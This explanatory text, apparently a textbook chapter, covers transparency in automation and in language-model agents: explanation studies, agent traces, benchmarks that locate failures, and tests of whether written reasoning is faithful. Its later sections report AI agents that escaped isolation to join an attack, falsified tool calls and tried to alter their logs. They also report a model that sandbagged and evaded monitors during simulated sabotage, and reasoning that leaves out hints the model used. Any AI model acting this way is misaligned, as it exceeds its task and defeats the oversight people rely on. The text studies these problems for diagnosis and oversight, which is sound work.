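The best amount of information may also depend on whether the researcher measures trust or understanding. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people in an online course who graded each other's essays. A program adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Participants saw their grade with one of three amounts of information, then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

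| Information | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Also how the program adjusts grades | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Also the peers' original grades and the adjustments | 3.89 | 2.77 |

People with a disappointing grade trusted the system less, except when they received the explanation without the figures. The amount of information made no clear difference to trust among people who got about the grade they expected. Kizilcec suggests the figures may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. The explanation also presented the method as a correction for unfair grading, so it may have worked partly by reassuring people.

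With only about 17 people per cell on average, the differences are imprecise, and three amounts of information are too few to establish the bell-shaped curve that Kizilcec proposes. The study also does not show that the lower trust was a mistake. A student who sees that one peer gave her a far lower grade than the rest may have found a real problem. Anyone who wanted to check the program would need the original grades, even if they made the average student less content.

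A 2013 experiment on how people correct an intelligent agent's mistakes also supports giving detail. It distinguished an explanation's *completeness* (how much of the system it covers) from its *soundness* (how accurately it describes what it covers). Participants understood the agent better when explanations were more complete, and considered them more worth reading. When soundness was very low, they found the task more demanding and lost trust in the explanations.

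The two results are compatible. People who want to correct an agent can use each additional fact about how it works, whereas Kizilcec's students couldn't change their grades on the page that displayed them. The 2013 result also shows that a short explanation isn't necessarily easy to understand. If a designer shortens it by misdescribing the system, the reader has to work out why the system doesn't behave as described.

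### A robot arm that shows its guesses

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, kept the robot's behaviour fixed and changed only how much it disclosed. They studied *shared autonomy*, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what she is reaching for and helps her. The arm follows a blend of the two commands:

u = (1 − α)uₕ + αuᵣ

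where uₕ is the person's command, uᵣ is the robot's, and α rises from 0 towards 1 as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. If the guess is wrong, she has to push against the help.

Twenty-five people put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a cluttered table. A sparse display drew a box around the object the robot took to be the target. A rich display drew boxes around all the candidate objects and gave the robot's confidence in each. Each display also had a spoken version.

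With any of the four displays, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than with no feedback. The rich versions were not significantly better than the sparse ones. Trust rose significantly only with the sparse display in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7 (p = 0.033). People's preferences also depended on the task. For the groceries, 52% chose the rich display and 24% the sparse one, but for the recycling, 16% chose the rich one and 48% the sparse one.

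A person who sees the box on the wrong object should usually correct the robot whatever its second guess is, so seeing the other guesses helps little with steering. The confidence figures could be more useful, since the arm pulls harder towards a guess when the robot is more confident in it, but showing them produced no measurable advantage.

The rich display might be better for finding faults, which the experiment did not ask anyone to do. Suppose the camera doesn't recognise the empty can. On the sparse display, the operator sees only that the robot has picked the wrong object. On the rich one, she could see that the can has no box, which suggests that the robot hasn't detected it. If the can had a box with a low figure instead, the robot would have detected it but misread her intention.

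In an earlier study, *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs to control nine robots. They rated a display with information both on the robots and at the edges of the screen highest for the quantity and quality of its information. Here too, though, average trust was highest for a different display, which had information only at the edges. The published test shows that trust differed among the four displays, but it does not establish that it differed between these two.

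### Detail on request

An operator can avoid most of the reading time by opening the details only when she needs them. The milk robot fails twice in 60 mornings, and a line that takes its owner 20 seconds to read saves her three minutes after each failure. Reading it every morning would take 20 minutes to save six, while reading it only after the failures would save the same six minutes and take 40 seconds.

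Kizilcec recommends letting people choose to find out more, and suggests that a system could explain its procedure when a result is likely to surprise them. But Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that, although greater transparency made people use automation more accurately, those who could choose the level were no more accurate than those with a fixed one. This may be because people have to judge whether a detail is worth opening before they know what it contains.

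Disclosure on request depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. A robot's owner will look for an explanation when it doesn't bring the milk, but not when it brings a carton that is a week out of date and reports success. For faults without an obvious symptom, the system has to show the relevant detail without being asked, for example when a reading differs too much from its predicted value.

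### Explaining before or after the task

An explanation can be less of a burden when people are less busy. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes two experiments on avoiding collisions at sea, which compared an imperfect aid with and without additional information. In the first, instructions before the task explained which attributes the aid used for its recommendations, and people followed its advice more and performed better. In the second, the aid displayed its confidence with each recommendation, which had no benefit. The experiments also differed in what information they gave, so timing may not explain the different results.

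An operator who has seen a plan in advance can use it to answer later questions without a new message. Suppose the robot shows its owner in the evening that it will go to the kitchen at seven the next morning, wait for daylight if it can't see the carton, and call her at half past if it is still waiting. If no milk has arrived by ten past seven, she can guess what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next, which covers all three levels of the SAT model. Researchers call this *displaced transparency*. It can also work when messages can't get through, as with a spacecraft, or with a drone whose signal an enemy is jamming.

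But knowing the plan can also lead the owner to miss a fault. If the robot has stopped because of a loose cable, the owner may assume it is waiting for daylight and leave it alone for another 20 minutes. A robot that explains its plan in advance must therefore report any departure from it, and the owner needs a way to tell when the robot can no longer report.

After the task, the robot's owner has more time to read, and she can use what she learns the next time. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. The people in those debriefings could question each other about their decisions. To hold a similar review with a robot, the owner would need a record of what it received and did that morning, including the details she had no reason to read at the time.

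## Traces and explanations from language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to do it. The software around the model can store every step in a *trace*, a record of what the agent received, produced and did. A review needs this kind of record, but a trace can be far too long to read, and much of it may be the model's own description of its work, which can be wrong.

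### Records of events and the model's account of itself

An agent can expose six kinds of information:

| Information | Where it comes from | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Logged by the surrounding software | What the model had to work with |
| Tool calls and results | Logged by the surrounding software | What the agent did and what each tool returned |
| Written reasoning | Written by the model as it works | Possible reasons for an action |
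| Final summary | Written by the model at the end | What the model claims to have done |
| Stated confidence | Written by the model | How sure the model claims to be |
| Report of its own errors | Written by the model | Errors that the model recognised and disclosed |

Inputs, tool calls and tool results are records of events. Everything else in the table is the model's account of itself. A record can also mislead, because a tool result shows only what the tool returned, which may be false.

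An agent's stated reasoning can contradict its recorded actions within a single step. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, give an example in which an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the task. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the search had taken place. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that mismatches between reasoning and action made up 13.2% of the failures they recorded in teams of language-model agents.

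### One wrong result and a confident summary

Suppose the owner of the milk robot also has an agent that does her shopping. On 10 September she asks it to order milk if the household needs any for the coming week. The agent leaves this trace:

| Step | Entry | Record or account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request: order milk if we need any for the next seven days | Record |
| 2 | Call to the fridge's stock service. Result: 6 cartons, last updated 3 September | Record |
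| 3 | Reasoning: there are six cartons in the fridge | Account |
| 4 | Call to the household's shopping history. Result: 5 cartons used per week | Record |
| 5 | Reasoning: six is more than five, so there is no need to order | Account |
| 6 | Summary: there is enough milk for the week, based on current stock and usual consumption. Confidence: 95% | Account |

The fridge contains one carton, because the household has drunk the other five since 3 September.

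The person who fixes the agent needs the full result at step 2, including its date. It shows him two separate faults. The stock service returned an old count, and the agent treated it as current. If he repairs only the service, the agent will make the same mistake the next time a tool returns old data. The trace doesn't show why the count was old. The fridge's scanner may have broken, or the service may have lost its connection and returned the last number it had. To find out which happened, he needs the service's log or a way to repeat the call.

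The owner only has to decide whether to use the answer, so she needs much less information and has no use for the service's log. If the summary had mentioned that the stock count was a week old, she would have checked the fridge.

The stated confidence doesn't help her either. It may be a fair estimate of how well the agent reasons from a correct count, but it leaves out the chance that the count is wrong. If the count is up to date 80% of the time, and the agent answers correctly from an up-to-date count 95% of the time, then the answer is right about 76% of the time (0.80 × 0.95), not counting cases where the agent happens to reach the right answer from an outdated count.

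*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a real system. Several agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had supplied substantial evidence.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

The milk trace has six steps, but real traces can have more than a hundred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the step that went wrong. Its dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on questions that required research, such as web searches.

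The researchers were looking for the *decisive error*. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that step corrected:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise 0

Here τ is the original run, τ′ is the run with that step corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

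In the milk trace, the decisive error is at step 3, where the agent takes the old count as current. Step 2 doesn't qualify, because the agent made a correct call and the tool returned bad data. Someone who relied on this label alone would change the agent and leave the stock service broken.

Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion, so the answer key involves some judgement.

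The researchers then gave the traces to GPT-4o in three ways. These are averages over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Reading the whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Reading one step at a time until an error appears | 32.1% | 14.2% |
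| Repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole trace helped the model compare the agents, but none of the three methods was much better than guessing at finding the step with the decisive error. On traces of 93 to 130 steps, they found almost none of these errors.

The model's answers can be useful even when they miss the exact step. In the hand-built system, the model came within five steps of the error 43% of the time when it read the whole trace. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures in that system. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, even though the model is unreliable on any single failure.

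These scores are a baseline from 2025. *Abduct, Act, Predict*, published later that year, had the model assess whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. This method found the right step in 47% of the traces from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from the hand-built system. Researchers are still developing new methods, such as *DCFA* (2026), and current models may do considerably better than GPT-4o.

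### Naming the error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande and colleagues asked models to find every error in a trace and name its type. The 148 traces contained 841 errors and came from agents that answered research questions or repaired software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located 55% of the errors in the research traces but got both the location and the type right for 18%. In the software traces, the figures were 24% and 5%.

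Trace length was again part of the problem. Models did worse on longer traces, and three of the eight could not process the software traces at all. The longest trace had about 7.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models take as input.

About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions. This share may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately provoked errors by limiting the software agent's output and pushing it to explore. Failures of the surrounding systems, such as a service that doesn't respond, were rare, but an agent often can't recover from them. Fixing errors in order of frequency would therefore leave some of the most damaging ones until last.

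Cemri and colleagues produced a list of 14 types of failure in teams of agents, known as MAST. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on the first 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines. OpenAI's o1 model then helped to label a collection of 1,642 traces. The researchers measured its agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The model agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but κ was only 0.77. Most types of failure are absent from most traces, so a model could agree with the experts most of the time by never reporting a failure. This one missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about 17% of those it reported were false alarms. The experts reached a κ of 0.88 among themselves, after three rounds of discussing and refining the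 definitions.

A correct label may still describe a symptom rather than a fault. Cemri and colleagues note that an agent may lack information because another agent withheld it, or because the agent itself ignored what it received or lost part of the conversation. In one trace, an agent didn't pass on the required format for a username and its supervising agent didn't ask, so the login failed repeatedly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes can interact in this way.

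The right list of failure types also depends on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private information. Some of the MAST types, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise there because the agents share no history. Other failures, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs, aren't covered by MAST.

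Labels can still lead to a fix. Cemri and colleagues found that many systems checked their work only superficially. In one case, ChatDev passed a chess program because its code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check of the overall goal, ChatDev's task success improved by 15.6%.

A pattern is a useful symptom only if it is more common in failures than in successes. Zhang and colleagues kept only failed runs, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* concentrates on runs with wrong results, so neither can show how often the same patterns occur in successful runs.

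### Testing a suspicion by running the agents again

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for testing a possible cause of a failure. It saves the state of every agent before each message, so a developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. In the milk trace, the developer could change the date at step 2 to the current one and the count to one carton. If the agent then ordered milk, the developer would know that it could handle a correct result.

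Fourteen people at Microsoft tried the tool on two tasks that a team of five agents had failed. In one, the agents had to find out how many times a baseball player had batted in the 1977 season. The two traces had 71 and 90 messages, and each was more than 6,000 words long.

In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors. Each had 15 minutes with AGDebugger and 15 with a simpler version that had no resets and no overview of the conversation. With AGDebugger, they read for about ten minutes before editing anything. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger. Participants described the errors equally well with both versions, but six people are too few to rule out a difference.

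In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded, perhaps because correcting one message doesn't stop an agent from making another mistake later. The definition of a decisive error avoids this problem by assuming that the later steps are corrected too.

A rerun is also imperfect evidence. AGDebugger can return an agent to the same web page but can't restore the page's full state at the time. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may succeed on the second attempt even if the edit had no effect. A developer should therefore repeat the run several times with and without the edit.

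### A record too large to read

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

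The investigators could work out the main sequence of events and how the agents had cooperated from this record. They also concluded that the agents probably wanted to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. The written reasoning was valuable because it showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

The investigators could estimate how much was missing because the transcripts and the messages recorded some of the same events. They chose 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them, and concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The transcripts didn't give the times of individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times. They could not explain why many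 of the agents stopped early on 12 July.

The investigators also could not rule out that agents had altered the record. Some agents believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to change them. Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified calls that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and they found no agent that had managed to edit its log afterwards. But a tool call is a reliable record only if the agent can't tamper with it, so developers should keep logs where agents can't access them.

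The record was also too large for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one failed to make clear that a deceptive action was malicious. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available. This suggests that reading traces remained difficult after the models of 2025, although this task was much harder than the benchmarks.

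GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the analysis agents may have shared faults with some of the agents they were investigating. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied but could not rule it out.

Developers can also use tools such as *TraceSIR* (2026), which condenses traces into diagnostic reports. The quality of these reports depends on the ability of the models that write them, so developers still need links from each conclusion to the trace entries that support it.

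### What makes people accept an answer

Most people who use an agent's answer will never open its trace. They see the summary, perhaps with an explanation, links to sources or a statement of confidence.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

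Sources probably help because people can check them, which fits the argument that explanations improve decisions when they allow verification. But the source has to contain the relevant evidence. A link to the fridge's stock page would help the owner if it showed when the cartons were counted, but not if it only repeated that there were six.

Designers can't rely on contradictions to warn people of mistakes, because a summary can be wrong but consistent, as the milk agent's is. If a newer model contradicts itself less often without making fewer mistakes, its users will lose a warning sign and may accept more wrong answers.

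Longer explanations can also make people trust a model's answers more than they should. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned internally. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate.

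The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer sounded doubtful. People's confidence became better calibrated. They also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, unlike people given the labels in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, though the tasks differed. The new wording could help only because the model's internal confidence contained information about which answers were right.

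Those questions required a single answer from a model. An agent that receives a wrong tool result can have high internal confidence for good reasons and still be wrong, as in the milk example. Its summary should therefore also state the weakest evidence behind the answer, such as a week-old count.

### Whether written reasoning shows why a model acted

Written reasoning seems to explain a model's behavior to users and to help people find faults. It can do either only if it includes what actually influenced the model.

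*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models the same questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

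These figures show how little a reader can conclude from silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has used a hint, and it admits this in 25% of such cases and never claims it falsely. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the model used it is still

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

If the reasoning does mention the hint, the reader can be certain in this example. A model's stated reasons can therefore help a reader find a fault, but the absence of a suspicious reason is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. METR's investigation fits this pattern, since METR learned a lot from the reasons that agents wrote down.

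A model could easily use the hints without writing about them, but it may have less freedom to leave out a long calculation that it needs for the task. OpenAI found similarly that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that Astra's *monitorability* is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by observing a model, for example by reading its reasoning. Gizmodo quotes the company's safety card as describing a "substantial decrease" from earlier models, and Axios reports that OpenAI considers the decline serious.

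Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage. Most of the findings come from tests of this kind, which show what the model can hide when told to but don't measure how often it hides anything in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning in unrelated text.

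The company also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. An operator may therefore have reason to rely on Astra more, even though an investigator has less evidence when it does violate them. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model uses tools. Monitoring can provide evidence from the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but the tests show that a monitor can also miss things.

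### When a model reports its own errors

A model can also write a separate report on what it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a *confession* after each answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded honest confessions, and admitting a violation did not reduce the reward for the answer. A single score for both would have created a stronger incentive to hide violations.

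The researchers tested the model in situations designed to make it misbehave. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unreported depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it had done so in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unreported. An operator needs this second figure to judge how much to trust a report that admits no violations.

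A confession can help a developer diagnose a fault by pointing him to a part of the trace he might not have read. He still has to check the confession against the tool calls, because it is part of the model's own account. An admission such as "I did not run the tests" may give a user enough reason to reject an answer without diagnosing the fault.

But a model can confess only to errors that it recognises, just as the 737 MAX could report only sensor faults that its own checks detected. The milk agent followed its instructions and didn't notice the date on the stock count, so an honest confession might report no errors. The developer could catch this fault more reliably with ordinary code that warns the owner when a stock count is more than a day old.
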